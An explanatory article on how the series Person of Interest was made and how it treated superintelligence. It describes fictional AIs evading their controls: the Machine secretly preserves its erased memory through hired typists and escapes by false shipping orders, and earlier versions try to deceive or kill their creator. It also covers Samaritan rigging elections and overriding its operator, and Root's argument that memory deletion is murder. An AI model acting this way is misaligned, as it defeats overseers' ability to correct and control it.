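# How Jonathan Nolan and Greg Plageman Made Person of Interest a Series About Superintelligence

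## What was Person of Interest, and why did its makers take it to CBS?

*Person of Interest* is an American television drama that aired on CBS from September 22, 2011, to June 21, 2016, with 103 episodes over five seasons. Jonathan Nolan created it, and he and Greg Plageman ran it together. Nolan had previously written films, several with his brother, the director Christopher Nolan, and Plageman had worked on police dramas. The series began as a crime show with a new case each week and ended as the story of a war between two artificial superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people.

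In *Person of Interest*, Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive billionaire and programmer, builds an AI for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The AI, called the Machine, searches phone calls, emails, card payments and camera footage for signs of the next terrorist attack. It also detects planned murders unrelated to terrorism, so its findings fall into two lists. The government acts on the "relevant" list, which holds threats to national security, and ignores the "irrelevant" list, which holds ordinary violent crimes. Finch has kept hidden access to the irrelevant list, but it gives him only a Social Security number. He knows that the number's owner will soon be involved in a violent crime, but not when, or whether that person is the victim or the perpetrator.

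Finch is physically frail and cannot stop crimes himself, so he hires John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former CIA officer the agency believes is dead. Reese is homeless and drinking when Finch finds him. Joss Carter (Taraji P. Henson), a New York homicide detective, first hunts Reese and later becomes an ally. Reese blackmails Lionel Fusco (Kevin Chapman), a corrupt detective, into helping, and Fusco slowly turns honest. Root (Amy Acker), a hacker and contract killer who reveres the Machine as a god, joins later. So does Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi), a government assassin who spent years working through the relevant list without knowing where it came from.

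The early show was a procedural, a series in which each episode sets up and closes a separate case, as in *Law & Order* and *CSI*. In a serial, the story continues from one episode to the next, and a viewer who starts in the middle is soon lost. CBS had filled much of its schedule with procedurals. Nolan and Plageman wanted their show to be both a procedural and a serial.

### Where the idea came from

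Nolan traced his interest in surveillance to his childhood in England. In World Screen's *Exclusive Interview* with him and Plageman, he recalled that the police and MI5 were backing security cameras everywhere in response to IRA bombings. Even as a boy he understood that there were more cameras than people to watch them, and he wondered about the stories that the cameras caught and nobody saw. There were hardly any cameras in Chicago when he moved there at 11 or 12, but they began to go up in American cities after 2001. In TIME's *The Real Government Data-Mining Program Behind the Machine on Person of Interest* in June 2013, he explained that the Machine came from the idea that no staff could ever watch so much footage, so only automation could deal with it.

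Nolan had already used part of the idea in *The Dark Knight* (2008), where Batman turns Gotham's cell phones into a surveillance system to find the Joker. His engineer, Lucius Fox, objects that this is too much power for anyone and destroys the system. According to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), Nolan realized while writing the film that processing so much data would require neural networks, software that learns patterns from examples, but the Batman films had no room to explore this. They also left out the everyday crimes that fill the comic books, because Batman was always busy with a supervillain. The series took up both subjects and divided Bruce Wayne's role between two characters, giving Finch the money and technology and Reese the violence.

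Unlike Batman, who destroys his system, Finch keeps using his. When the science-fiction site io9 asked Nolan about this in 2011, for *Jonathan Nolan tells us why Person of Interest embraces the surveillance technology Batman rejected*, he answered that the times had changed. He wrote the film's phone scenes in 2005, when mass surveillance was still a question. Six years later he thought it was a given. Finch has built the system and cannot take it back, so he can only decide what to do with the little information he can still get out of it.

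The third source was reporting on real programs. John Poindexter, a retired admiral notorious for his part in the Iran-Contra affair, had run a project named Total Information Awareness at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which tried to find terrorists by searching pooled data about everyone. Congress shut it down over privacy concerns. Nolan said in NPR's *Abrams And Nolan Nab A 'Person Of Interest'* (2011) that the work had moved to the National Security Agency and become secret, and that the only science fiction in his premise was a government competent enough to complete the project. TIME noted that a PBS *Frontline* investigation supported his claim that the work had become secret. The makers relied heavily on the journalist Shane Harris, whose book *The Watchers* covers Poindexter's career and who spoke to the production more than once. They also consulted former NSA and CIA employees.

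The bare number, the detail that looks most like a writer's trick, came from this research. Nolan told io9 that Poindexter and others designing such systems had converged on tracking people by numbers instead of names to protect privacy under total surveillance. The Social Security number was the obvious choice because it already existed. In Smithsonian magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society* (October 2013), he added that a conscientious builder would worry about officials using the system against political rivals, and that the simplest protection is a black box, which takes in everything and lets out only the answer. Nolan compared it to Gmail, whose users accept that software reads their mail as long as no human does, a comparison he had also used when pitching the show. The number therefore has a reason to exist within the story, and it gives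 each episode its puzzle of whether the person is a victim or a perpetrator.

The AI followed from the same reasoning. Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that a machine would have to be at least as smart as a human being to work out what a human being intends.

### Who made it, and for whom

Nolan first told J. J. Abrams, the producer and co-creator of *Lost*, the idea several hours into a meeting about film projects. Abrams told NPR he liked it because it "felt like a superhero show without capes." His company, Bad Robot, produced the pilot with Warner Bros. Television, according to TheWrap's *Michael Emerson Is a 'Person of Interest' Again for J.J. Abrams*. CBS paid to broadcast the show but Warner Bros. owned it, which mattered a great deal when the series ended.

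Nolan had never worked in television. He had spent more than a decade writing feature films, much of it alone in an office on the Warner Bros. lot, and told World Screen that he wanted the company of a writers' room. In the Los Angeles Times' *'Dark Knight's' Jonathan Nolan takes his tales to TV* (2011), he also called it "kind of tragic" that a film writer learns a character's voice and then has to throw the character away.

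Plageman brought television experience, having written for *NYPD Blue* and for *Cold Case*, a CBS procedural. He joined once Nolan had a pilot script, to work out how to shoot it and how to turn it into a series. He and Nolan became the showrunners, the writer-producers in charge from week to week. A showrunner has more authority than a screenwriter has on a film, which Nolan took some time to realize. In Entertainment Weekly's tenth-anniversary interview in September 2021, Plageman remembered Nolan fidgeting during the pilot shoot and asking whether he could give the director a note. Plageman told him he could fire the director if he wanted to.

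In TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Reflect on the Drama's Journey* in June 2016, Nolan said the show went to CBS because the network had "a great tradition of compelling procedural storytelling" and the idea suited it. He insisted that nobody had tricked CBS and that he and Plageman had told the network from the start that the show was about AI. But Plageman told Entertainment Weekly that he knew from long experience what CBS wanted, that they were taking the show somewhere else, and that it felt almost like getting in under a disguise. Both accounts can be true, since CBS could have known that the show was about AI and still believed it was buying a crime show.

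Nolan told Entertainment Weekly that they pitched the show to every network. During the meeting, one of them would put a cell phone on the coffee table and mention that the NSA could turn on its microphone and listen, even when the phone was off. Some of the people they pitched to wanted a simpler show. They asked what the Machine looked like, apparently hoping for a giant robot, and were told that it had no look and that viewers would come to know it by what it was looking at. Others asked whether the series could just be about catching the terrorists, without the odd pair and their irrelevant numbers.

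The irrelevant numbers, however, made it a weekly show. When Collider asked Nolan in August 2011 how he had found an idea that could carry a different plot each week, he said he had not set out to write any particular type of series. He said he had begun with scraps of information that fell out of the national security apparatus and would go unnoticed unless someone was listening, and a case of the week followed naturally from that. He had grown up on *Magnum, P.I.* and *The Equalizer*, both shows about men who help a new stranger every episode.

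### A closed case and a longer story

In later years, Nolan most often named *The X-Files* as the model for the show. In that 1990s series, two FBI agents investigate a new strange case most weeks while a conspiracy story develops across episodes. In The A.V. Club's *The exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook will destroy the world*, published as the final season began in 2016, Nolan described sitting in a New York hotel with Plageman during the pilot shoot, trying to work out how anyone could make 22 or 23 episodes a year and keep them engaging. They decided to tell a complete story every week while building a larger one "slowly, piece by piece."

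His reason was the length of a broadcast season. Each episode of a pure serial has to advance the main plot because it has little else to offer. Over 22 episodes a year, the writers run out of good developments and start inventing bad ones. Nolan said a serial of that length ends up as a soap opera: "You're going to burn story just because you have to do 22 episodes." When an episode has a case that is resolved within the hour, it already has a beginning and an end. The larger story can then advance by a single scene or not at all, and the writers can save a revelation for when it will have the most effect. Nolan added that some of his favorite episodes had no necessary connection to the larger plot.

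The argument applies to long seasons and is much weaker for a cable drama with about ten episodes. Combining self-contained and continuing stories also makes the writers' work harder, as Nolan admitted to World Screen, because each script has to finish one story and advance another. He told HeyUGuys that the staff had to produce an episode roughly every two weeks. He already had this plan in August 2011, before any episode had aired, when he told Collider that he had always loved shows that combined both approaches and told the Los Angeles Times that with a story this big "you have to know to save things for later."

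The first three episodes follow the plan closely. In the pilot, the number belongs to a prosecutor, Diane Hansen. Reese follows her, thinking she is a likely victim, and discovers that she is working with a ring of corrupt police officers and plans to have a colleague murdered. He stops the killing and exposes her in open court. That closes the case, but by the end of the episode Reese also has control over Fusco, and Carter is looking for Reese.

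The second episode, "Ghosts," which Plageman and Nolan wrote together, concerns a teenage girl who supposedly died with the rest of her family. Reese kills the hitman who is after her, and she goes home to her aunt. In flashbacks, Finch shows an early version of the Machine to his partner, Nathan Ingram, in 2002, and Ingram questions what becomes of the irrelevant crimes in 2007. In the present, a memorial bust reveals that Ingram died in 2010, but the episode doesn't explain how.

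In the third episode, "Mission Creep," Reese joins a gang of army veterans who rob banks. Their last job is to steal a file labeled "Elias, M." from a police evidence room. The man who ordered the theft passes the file on and is later found murdered, and the episode takes the story no further. Nolan recalled in 2016 that this episode offered a glimpse of Enrico Colantoni's character, the crime boss Elias, but viewers saw only the name on the file. Colantoni first appeared in episode seven, and the ending of that episode started a fight with CBS about what kind of show this was.

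### The table read and the disputed scene

The series nearly failed before filming began, at the table read, where the cast reads the script aloud for the studio and the network. Nolan told Entertainment Weekly that theirs must have been the worst ever held. The pilot depends on Finch explaining its premise at length, but Emerson, who played Finch, could not attend, so the executives listened to someone else read page after page of explanation. Nolan had agreed to read the stage directions and stumbled through them. He and Plageman left convinced that the project was dead.

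Plageman said that people then panicked and talked about recasting. Someone in authority asked Nolan to cut the entire Central Park scene in which Finch tells Reese what the Machine is, arguing that no audience would sit through it. They refused because they thought Emerson could carry the scene, and Plageman didn't think they had lost a word of it. But Nolan told io9 in 2011 that they had cut another of Finch's speeches from the pilot, about his boyhood disappointment at living in the information age instead of the space age.

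Someone also asked whether the show needed to explain the numbers at all. In a 2014 article headlined *Person of Interest's Creators Had to Fight for the Show to Include A.I.*, io9 wrote that executives had pushed for the series never to mention where the numbers came from. Nolan's account in the article is milder. He said that early in development "someone asked us" whether they ever had to explain the numbers or reveal that there was a machine, and Plageman firmly replied that viewers had to understand that this was about AI. Nolan did not say who had asked, or that anyone had insisted. Plageman recalled that the objection to the Central Park scene was to its length. The two stories show that people with a say in the pilot wanted less explanation, but they are weak evidence that CBS objected to artificial intelligence as a subject.

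In August 2011, a journalist who had seen the pilot suggested to Nolan that the Machine was so implausible that the series might do better never to mention its workings again. "I'm afraid you're going to be disappointed," Nolan replied in TVLine's *Fall TV Mystery Solved!*. The series would explain the Machine one piece at a time.

By then CBS had little reason to worry. The finished pilot, with Emerson in it and the Central Park scene intact, tested better with audiences than any other CBS drama in 15 years. CBS moved *CSI* out of Thursday at nine, one of the most valuable hours on its schedule, to make room. Its press release for the premiere, reproduced in SpoilerTV's *Person of Interest* (2011), described the show as "a crime thriller" about a software genius and his program for pattern recognition, and did not use the words "artificial intelligence".

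## How did weekly cases give way to a continuing story, and what did CBS resist?

The weekly case never disappeared from *Person of Interest*. Emerson noted in June 2016, in CBR's *Person of Interest's Michael Emerson Promises Ultimate Sacrifice in Series Finale*, that the makers were still writing stand-alone episodes in the fifth season. But the case took up less of the hour over the years, and viewers had to remember more to follow the rest. Nolan and Plageman have described how CBS reacted to most of these changes, though they tell only their side of the disagreements and gave some of their accounts ten years later.

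### The heroes lose

The first departure, a small one, came in episode 4, "Cura Te Ipsum." Reese stops a doctor from murdering the man who raped her sister, then takes the man away himself. The screen cuts to black before viewers learn whether Reese kills him. Nolan told TV Insider that CBS had some questions about the ending but supported it. He suspected that most of the audience thought their cable had gone out, because broadcast shows didn't end that way. The episode persuaded him that the series could survive on good stand-alone stories if none of the planned serial material worked.

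In "Witness," episode 7, which aired on November 3, 2011, the number belongs to Charlie Burton, a mild schoolteacher on the run from the Russian mob. Reese protects him through most of the episode. Then Finch and Reese discover that Burton is really Elias, a crime boss who intends to take over the city's Mafia families. Elias warns them to stay out of his way and leaves. Finch and Reese have saved the person whose number came up, as they do every week, but this time saving him has left the city worse off.

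"Witness" was the first episode in which the longer story overturned the result of the weekly case. Tell-Tale TV's *13 Best Episodes of Person of Interest* (2018) called this the first shift toward a serial and said that the earlier cases had not been building up to anything. That overstates the break, since the bank robbers of episode 3 had already stolen a file with Elias's name on it. A reporter who met Nolan at New York Comic Con in October 2011 had also noticed the longer story, writing in *NYCC 2011 Michael Emerson, Jonathan Nolan Discuss Person of Interest's Future* (2011) that the latest episode had finally delivered a decent cliffhanger and that the serial was stronger than its "procedural veil."

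Nolan told Entertainment Weekly in 2021 that CBS was very unhappy with the ending, which led to their first fight over the show's identity. The network maintained that the heroes could not simply lose. Nolan and Plageman answered that they were building a set of recurring villains like Batman's, that Elias would be back, and that the heroes would catch him eventually. They also argued that victories mean little if the heroes never lose.

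The argument escalated until CBS did not want to air "Witness". Nolan said the production schedule saved the episode. He and Plageman refused to change the ending and had no other episode ready, so without "Witness" CBS would have been an episode short during the November sweeps, when audience measurements help set local advertising prices. CBS relented and aired it. Nolan and Plageman kept their side of the bargain by having Carter arrest Elias in episode 19.

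CBS had more success resisting "No Good Deed." Henry Peck, an analyst at the National Security Agency, comes close to discovering the Machine and tries to tell the press. The government decides to kill him, and Finch and Reese have to protect him. The weekly case therefore leads back to the Machine, the secret source of all the numbers. Nolan told Entertainment Weekly that the writers had discussed the idea as early as the material for the original pitch, and that they submitted it to CBS as episode 5. The network asked what on earth it was. Besides its concern about serialization, it objected that the show had only just established its premise and that it was too soon to start taking it apart. Nolan thought this was fair. The writers put the outline away and brought it back as episode 22.

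The delay probably improved the episode. By then, viewers had seen ordinary criminals threaten some twenty people, so a man whom the government wanted dead because of the Machine was a new kind of case. The episode aired in May 2012, just over a year before Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. Truthdig's *This TV Show Predicted NSA Surveillance Right Down to the Edward Snowden*, citing The New Yorker, says the writers invented the character 16 months before they heard of Snowden, though by Nolan's account the idea was older.

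### Three episodes at a time

The first season ended a week later with "Firewall." The number belongs to Caroline Turing, a therapist whom HR, a ring of corrupt police officers and officials, has agreed to kill. Reese protects her while the FBI hunts him. Turing turns out to be Root, who ordered her own murder to draw Finch out and find the Machine, and she kidnaps him. Reese then appeals to the Machine through a street camera, and a payphone rings.

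This repeated the trick from "Witness", with a false victim and a defeat, but this time the season ended there and viewers had to wait until September. Root had also used the weekly format against the heroes, knowing that a threatened person's number would bring them to her. GamesRadar's *Person of Interest Catching Up With Season One* observed that the series revealed itself as science fiction only in this final moment. It did not attribute the delay to embarrassment about the genre. Stand-alone episodes let viewers come for the action and follow as much of the mystery as they liked.

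Plageman told Entertainment Weekly that he and Nolan hoped to keep CBS satisfied after that by limiting each continuing story to about three episodes. They would tell one across the end of one season and the start of the next, finish it, and begin another. They could return to the same villain later, and in the meantime the network would leave them alone. A viewer who came in at the wrong moment would be lost for two or three weeks at most. But Plageman remembered the period as difficult, because CBS knew what its brand was and he and Nolan kept trying to change it.

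The second season opened in September 2012 according to this plan. Each episode still had its own number, but the writers fitted the weekly case into the search for Finch, as the synopses in Microsoft's *The Contingency* show. In the first episode, Reese looks for Finch with help from Carter and Fusco, and the Machine gives him the number of a new stranger to protect. In the second, it gives him a number from a cold case, which leads him to Root's childhood and closer to Finch.

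The Machine's role also changed. In TVLine's *Fall TV Preview* (2012), Nolan described it as a fifth character alongside Reese, Finch, Carter and Fusco. It had not dealt directly with Reese in the first season, but now it was contacting him, and the writers could explore how it communicated and what it wanted. Nolan insisted that this was not a "quantum shift." He said the writers could draw on a range of villains as needed, from local criminals such as Elias to federal figures from Reese's and Finch's pasts, which left room for viewers who cared only about the weekly case.

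### An episode almost without its stars

"Relevance," episode 16 of the second season, went furthest from the usual format. Finch and Reese are off screen for most of the hour. The episode follows Sameen Shaw and her partner, who kill terrorists for the government without knowing that their information comes from the Machine. When the partner starts asking about the source, their employers try to kill them both. Finch and Reese arrive only then, because Shaw's number has come up, and she refuses to join them.

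The episode still has a case of the week, but it is told from the victim's side. The audience sees the two regular heroes as Shaw does, as strangers who turn up with an unlikely offer of help. The episode also shows the relevant list in use, the half of the premise that earlier episodes had left out.

Nolan made his directing debut with "Relevance," which he wrote with Amanda Segel, who had written "Witness." He told Entertainment Weekly that after 38 episodes he and the writers were getting restless with the format. A show this popular would normally have led to talk of a spin-off, and they decided to put the spin-off inside the show. He also recalled that people at the pitch meetings had wanted a series about catching terrorists, and "Relevance" used that premise for one episode.

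There was a practical reason to bring in Shaw, who joined the regular cast along with Root in season three. Nolan told TV Insider that relying on two actors for 100 episodes will exhaust them both. More characters made the schedule easier, and each could have a separate relationship with every other. Those relationships carry over from week to week whatever the case is, so a larger cast made even the self-contained episodes more serialized. Neither Nolan nor Plageman has described any objection from CBS to "Relevance."

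### Reality catches up

In June 2013, a month after the second season ended, newspapers reported Snowden's first leaks, which revealed PRISM, an NSA program that collected data from internet companies. Plageman told TIME that they had tried to keep the show "five minutes in the future" and that reality had got slightly ahead of them. At San Diego Comic-Con that summer, Nolan said he was unabashed about making science fiction. According to the Paley Center, a television museum in New York that hosted a panel on the series in October, he responded to the leaks by saying that the third season would go further into science fiction now that reality had caught up.

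The leaks explain at most part of the change. The writers had finished the second season before the public heard of PRISM, and in that season the Machine had already arranged to move its own hardware out of everyone's reach. The leaks did take away some of the show's novelty, because mass surveillance, which had seemed like speculation in 2011, was now in the news every day. Nolan told Smithsonian magazine in October 2013 that, as far as he and Plageman knew, human-level machine intelligence was the part of the premise that was still fiction, and that the second half of the current season would explore it.

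The writers first had to finish the police story. In io9's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, from January 2014, Nolan and Plageman said they thought of the third season as two chapters separated by Carter's death. The first was about HR and corruption in New York, and the second was about Decima, a private intelligence company run by a former British spy named Greer.

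Carter brings down HR in "The Crossing," which aired on November 19, 2013. HR's last free member, a policeman named Simmons, then shoots her dead in the street. In the next episode, "The Devil's Share," the team tries to reach the wounded Reese before he can murder Simmons. A procedural depends on its regular characters returning each week, and Carter's death permanently removed one of the original four.

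The day after the broadcast, Nolan told TVLine that he had warned the cast at the start that nothing lasts forever (*Person Of Interest EPs Defend Shocking Twist, Talk Unscripted Kiss*, 2013). He and Plageman had promised the actors not to make them "spin wheels for 200 episodes." Plageman gave the example of *NYPD Blue*, which had a weekly case but also killed off leading characters, so viewers cared more about the ones who were left. Asked about second thoughts, Nolan said that everyone involved had concerns, including the network, but he did not say what CBS's were. In 2016, Plageman gave TV Insider a more practical explanation, citing the "logistics of Taraji leaving the show" and the writers' need to find a compelling way to write her out. Both reasons may have contributed.

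### A second all-knowing character

Samaritan, a rival AI without the limits Finch built into the Machine, entered the story midway through the third season. Nolan told Roffman (2014), in *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 3 Finale Post-Mortem*, that the writers had considered waiting until the end of season four to switch it on. They decided during the third season to go ahead, and Samaritan came online in the finale on May 13, 2014.

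CBS resisted the Samaritan story longest. Nolan told TV Insider that things became "a little contentious." He said the network could accept one invisible, all-knowing character but was less happy about two. Plageman added that Samaritan stayed a whole season longer than CBS wanted. Nolan believed the executives had expected the story to play itself out.

Their expectation was reasonable, because earlier villains had come and gone. Carter could arrest Elias, and the series could put Root in a psychiatric hospital for several episodes while it told other stories. The three-episode arcs worked because the heroes could deal with each enemy fairly quickly. Nolan told the network that nobody can quickly defeat an enemy that sees and knows everything, and that the writers could not introduce one and then drop it.

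Samaritan also changed the stand-alone episodes. At the end of season three, Root gives the team false identities that hide them from Samaritan, and they have to live ordinary lives with regular jobs. Nolan told Roffman that they would now have to sneak off and be superheroes in their spare time. He promised io9 that the irrelevant numbers would keep coming, because nobody who knew that a New Yorker was about to be murdered could ignore it. But every rescue now risked exposing the team to Samaritan. A newcomer could watch a season-one case and ignore the conspiracy, but by season four had to understand it to see why Reese had a day job.

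### What CBS stood to lose

Plageman told TV Insider that CBS was respectful and mainly wanted to keep the show from becoming too opaque for new viewers. He and Nolan tried to make viewers care about each week's number even if they could not follow three scenes in the episode. Sometimes they dropped the format and made an entirely serialized episode. Plageman found it "completely understandable" that CBS wanted fewer of these, given the large number of episodes and the lack of streaming.

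Streaming mattered because a new viewer at the start of season four had 68 episodes, nearly 50 hours, to catch up on. *Person of Interest* did not reach Netflix until September 2015, four years after the premiere. Until then, newcomers could buy the DVDs or start in the middle. In a call with reporters that September, transcribed as *Michael Emerson Talks Person Of Interest* (2015), Plageman blamed the delay on studio and network rules for reruns and streaming. He conceded that after enough episodes the show "does become an obstacle unto itself."

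Nolan accepted much of this reasoning. He told World Screen that a huge part of the audience didn't have time to watch every week, and he called the self-contained story television's most durable form. But the weekly formula lost viewers too. The science-fiction novelist Peter Watts was among the people most likely to enjoy what the series later became, but he gave up after a month. He explained on his blog that the show had reduced the Machine to a "fortune-cookie dispenser" that supplied one clue per adventure.

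The audience grew while the writers worked in short arcs. TVWeb's *Person of Interest Checks In to Comic-Con 2013 with Hotel Key Cards* (2013) reported that the average rose by 12 percent in the second season, to 16.2 million viewers, making the show the third most-watched drama on television. For the third season, CBS moved it from Thursday at nine to Tuesday at ten, and viewership fell. The table shows audiences in millions. The figures for first and last episodes include only same-day viewers. The season averages include some delayed viewing, and the last column includes recordings more fully.

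| Season | Time slot (Eastern) | First episode, same day | Last episode, same day | Season average | Average with recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2011–12) | Thursday, 9 p.m. | 13.3 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| 2 (2012–13) | Thursday, 9 p.m. | 14.3 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 17.9 |
| 3 (2013–14) | Tuesday, 10 p.m. | 12.4 | 11.0 | 14.1 | 16.2 |
| 4 (2014–15) | Tuesday, 10 p.m. | 10.6 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 13.1 |

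The decline began months before Samaritan appeared, though CBS may have blamed Samaritan for it. The third season's first episode drew almost two million fewer same-day viewers than the second season's. The later time slot and the heavier continuing story arrived in the same season, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. Viewership kept falling in season four, when the slot stayed the same and Samaritan was in charge of the world, which is better evidence for CBS's worry but not proof. By then, Variety reported, the show ranked only 54th among viewers aged 18 to 49.

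### An argument, or a disguise?

The show's makers gave conflicting accounts of their dealings with CBS. In the September 2015 press call, Plageman said that they had "snuck in a lot of somewhat subversive ideas," using the procedural format as cover. In June 2016, just before the finale, TV Insider asked how CBS had felt about the show's serial storytelling, and Nolan replied, "It never really became an argument." He allowed that there had been some friction over Samaritan but denied ever lying to the network. That same month, Emerson told CBR that Nolan and Plageman had grown bolder over the years and more willing to "do battle" with people at CBS who kept trying to rein them in.

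In September 2021, Nolan told Entertainment Weekly about the fight over "Witness." Five years earlier, he had praised the episode to TV Insider, including its last shot and the Nina Simone song, without mentioning that CBS had nearly refused to air it. Plageman said in the same interview that it was almost as if they had "snuck in, in sheep's clothing." Both men also said that CBS and Warner Bros. had been supportive.

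Nolan's two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether there was an argument. The later one is more convincing because it names an episode, describes an objection and explains why CBS gave way. Emerson's remark, made in the same month that Nolan was playing the conflict down, also supports it. Nolan had reason to be polite in 2016 because CBS had not yet broadcast his finale.

CBS's objections support Nolan's side on the separate question of whether he and Plageman deceived the network. CBS saw "Witness" before it aired and objected. It had "No Good Deed" postponed after reading the outline, and it complained about Samaritan while that story was on the air. Plageman's talk of sneaking describes how they treated the audience better than how they treated the executives. In 2015, he said that broadcast viewers treat a show as comfort food and want the same thing every week, and that he and Nolan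 had startled them.

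## What did the series say about superintelligence?

The long story that worried CBS was about whether people can control something more intelligent than they are. Finch doubts it, so he cripples the Machine before giving it to the government. Root thinks he has committed a crime against a living mind. Greer, the former spy who brings Samaritan into the world, thinks people should let an AI govern them.

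### What Finch did to the Machine

The Machine provides only a Social Security number, which protects people from whoever reads its findings, including Finch. When the novelist Watts returned to the show in 2015, he noticed that Finch trusts nobody, not even himself, to spy on everyone all the time.

Finch also wanted to protect people from the Machine, so he made it delete its memory every night at midnight. The recap site Mark Watches noted that the Machine sends out the day's numbers before the deletion.

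The series revealed the reasons for this gradually. In a flashback in the second-season premiere, the young Machine saves Finch from a distracted driver, and he scolds it for protecting him in particular when it should be protecting everyone. In "Zero Day," near the end of that season, he says it had "imprinted" on him as a child does on a parent. An AI that watches a whole country and is attached to one man might do terrible things for his sake. Without memories, the attachment cannot grow.

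The season four episode "Prophets" gives a better reason for Finch to keep the Machine from remembering. He built more than forty versions before the one that worked, and each tried to deceive or kill him within hours of coming online. The critic Abigail Nussbaum, in PopMatters' *This Is the Next World*, writes that his only solution was to teach the Machine to care about the people it observes. He gave it good values but did not trust them enough to let it remember anything. Plageman told The A.V. Club that Finch was never comfortable building something more intelligent than people and expecting to keep controlling it.

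Flashbacks in the fifth season show that Finch hesitated over the nightly deletion of the Machine's memories. Doux Reviews, a fan site, noted that he now wonders whether the Machine could have defended itself better against Samaritan without the deletions.

### How the Machine kept its memory

"Zero Day," which aired on May 2, 2013, begins as a weekly case. The Machine, damaged by a virus, has been silent for ten days when it sends the number of Ernest Thornhill, the head of a data-entry company who has been buying up pay phones. Nobody can find him. Finch and Root go to his office and discover that the Machine invented him, set up the company in his name and hired its staff. Before its memories are deleted, the Machine prints them out, and the clerks enter them again without knowing what they are typing.

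Viewers saw problems with this at once. One reader commenting on the Doux Reviews write-up of the episode calculated that retyping a single terabyte in a day would take about two million fast typists working without a break. Others replied that the Machine needed to save only the essentials, like the hero of *Memento*, the film based on a Nolan short story, who leaves himself notes because he cannot form new memories. That answers the objection about typing, but not another reader's question about how the Machine could tell a terrorist plot from an ordinary murder with only one day's data. Plots take months, and the series never really explained how the Machine could recognize them.

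The idea behind the scene is sound, even if the office is implausible. Finch restricted what the Machine could store, and the Machine obeyed. But he had not prohibited it from hiring people, so it stored its memories with them.

The virus also sets off an emergency procedure in which the Machine restarts and calls a particular pay phone, and whoever answers gets complete access to the Machine for 24 hours. Root answers, but Finch has diverted the call so that Reese hears it too. In the next episode, "God Mode," they all reach the nuclear facility where the government kept the Machine and find it gone. It had used false orders to have itself shipped away, server by server. Finch then admits that years earlier he hid code in the Machine that would free it if anyone attacked it.

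### Root's case for freeing it

Root argues that a system cannot predict human behavior without understanding it, so the Machine must be at least as intelligent as a person. Nolan had made the same point about his premise. Root goes further and says that anything so intelligent is alive, which makes the deletion Finch has scheduled for every midnight a murder. When Finch insists that he only made a system, she answers, "You created an intelligence. A life. And then you ripped out its voice," in an exchange that PopMatters quotes.

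Her argument has a gap, because a system could be intelligent enough to predict people without being able to suffer or caring whether it continues. The series tries to fill this gap by showing how hard the Machine works to save its memories, but that evidence is ambiguous. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any system with a goal will try to preserve itself, because it cannot reach the goal if someone switches it off or alters it. A Machine that felt nothing might still have hired the typists, since it needs a memory to prevent murders.

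Nolan sympathized with Root. In io9's *Person of Interest's Nolan*, published on the day of the second-season finale, he said that "she does occasionally shoot people, but she also has a point," and that a newly sentient Machine might have mixed feelings about a man who was both its creator and its captor. The A.V. Club's reviewer also thought Root's talk of setting the Machine free had begun to sound less like paranoia. But viewers did not see until 17 months later that failed versions of the Machine had tried to kill Finch, so in 2013 they heard Root's side without Finch's strongest evidence against it.

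Once free, the Machine chooses Root to speak for it, though she cares little about other people. Early in the third season it keeps her in a psychiatric hospital while they argue about whether people deserve compassion. Nussbaum reads this as the Machine doing for Root what Finch had done for it. Root asks Finch how badly he had to break the Machine to make it care about people so much, and he answers that caring is what made it work.

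By the final season, Root makes a more practical argument: they are losing to an AI with no such restraints. Finch gives in late in the season. TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses on Finch's New Mindset, Root's Evolution* reports that the Machine, which by then speaks in Root's voice, tells him it can do anything he wants it to.

### Samaritan and the people who serve it

Arthur Claypool, a former colleague of Finch's, built Samaritan in parallel with the Machine but made it an open system, so its operators can see everything it collects and concludes. io9's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television* (2016) also pointed out that the Machine responds to threats of violence, while Samaritan removes problems before there is any threat, because its goal is order. In season four, Samaritan rigs an election, plants software in schoolchildren's computers and buys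 newspapers to get rid of troublesome journalists. It also takes over a small town to hide a brain-implant factory.

Samaritan does not stay this open. When Control, who runs the government's side of the program, asks to see a suspect's laptop, Samaritan refuses, which shows that she had access to its answers only while it chose to give them.

Greer does not object to this. He grew up in England during the Blitz and spent the Cold War in British intelligence, where he discovered that his superior was a double agent. Nolan told io9 in 2014 that viewers should not call Greer a fascist, because Greer had spent his life fighting fascism and had concluded that "humans make terrible rulers." The A.V. Club's review of "The Cold War," the episode that shows Greer's past in flashbacks, observed that he had only moved his allegiance from a human to an AI.

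In "The Cold War", Samaritan also makes its best case by stopping all crime in New York for a day, including the murders that Finch's team would normally have to prevent one at a time. Then it lets crime surge to force the Machine into the open. The two AIs speak through Root and a small boy, and disagree about whether people do better with free will or with firm guidance. The episode shows that Samaritan can save lives, but also that it will sacrifice them to win an argument.

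Others serve Samaritan for more ordinary reasons. Claire Mahoney, a gifted student who lost her parents in an accident, follows online puzzles that turn out to be Samaritan's recruiting test. Finch warns her, but she serves Samaritan because she wants a world with some order in it. Nolan told The A.V. Club that Samaritan's staff believe much of what it stands for. He compared them to Facebook's employees, who he was sure do not think they are working for the company that will destroy the world, and added, "But, you know, they are." Plageman compared Greer to Root because both preach loyalty to a greater god.

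### The privacy terrorists

The series was much less sympathetic to people who object to surveillance altogether. Its main example is Vigilance, a group that kidnaps and kills in the name of privacy in season three. Nolan called its members "crypto patriots" in his January 2014 interview with io9. In that season's finale, they learn that Greer secretly created the group so that its attacks would frighten the government into switching Samaritan on.

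Dave Maass worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online. He said in *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb* that he was glad to see the end of "the silly 'privacy terrorist' story arc." He otherwise liked the show and thought it translated his organization's daily work for a popular audience. He did not explain his complaint, but a privacy campaigner would understandably object that the show's best-known opponents of surveillance were murderers who were unknowingly working for the other side.

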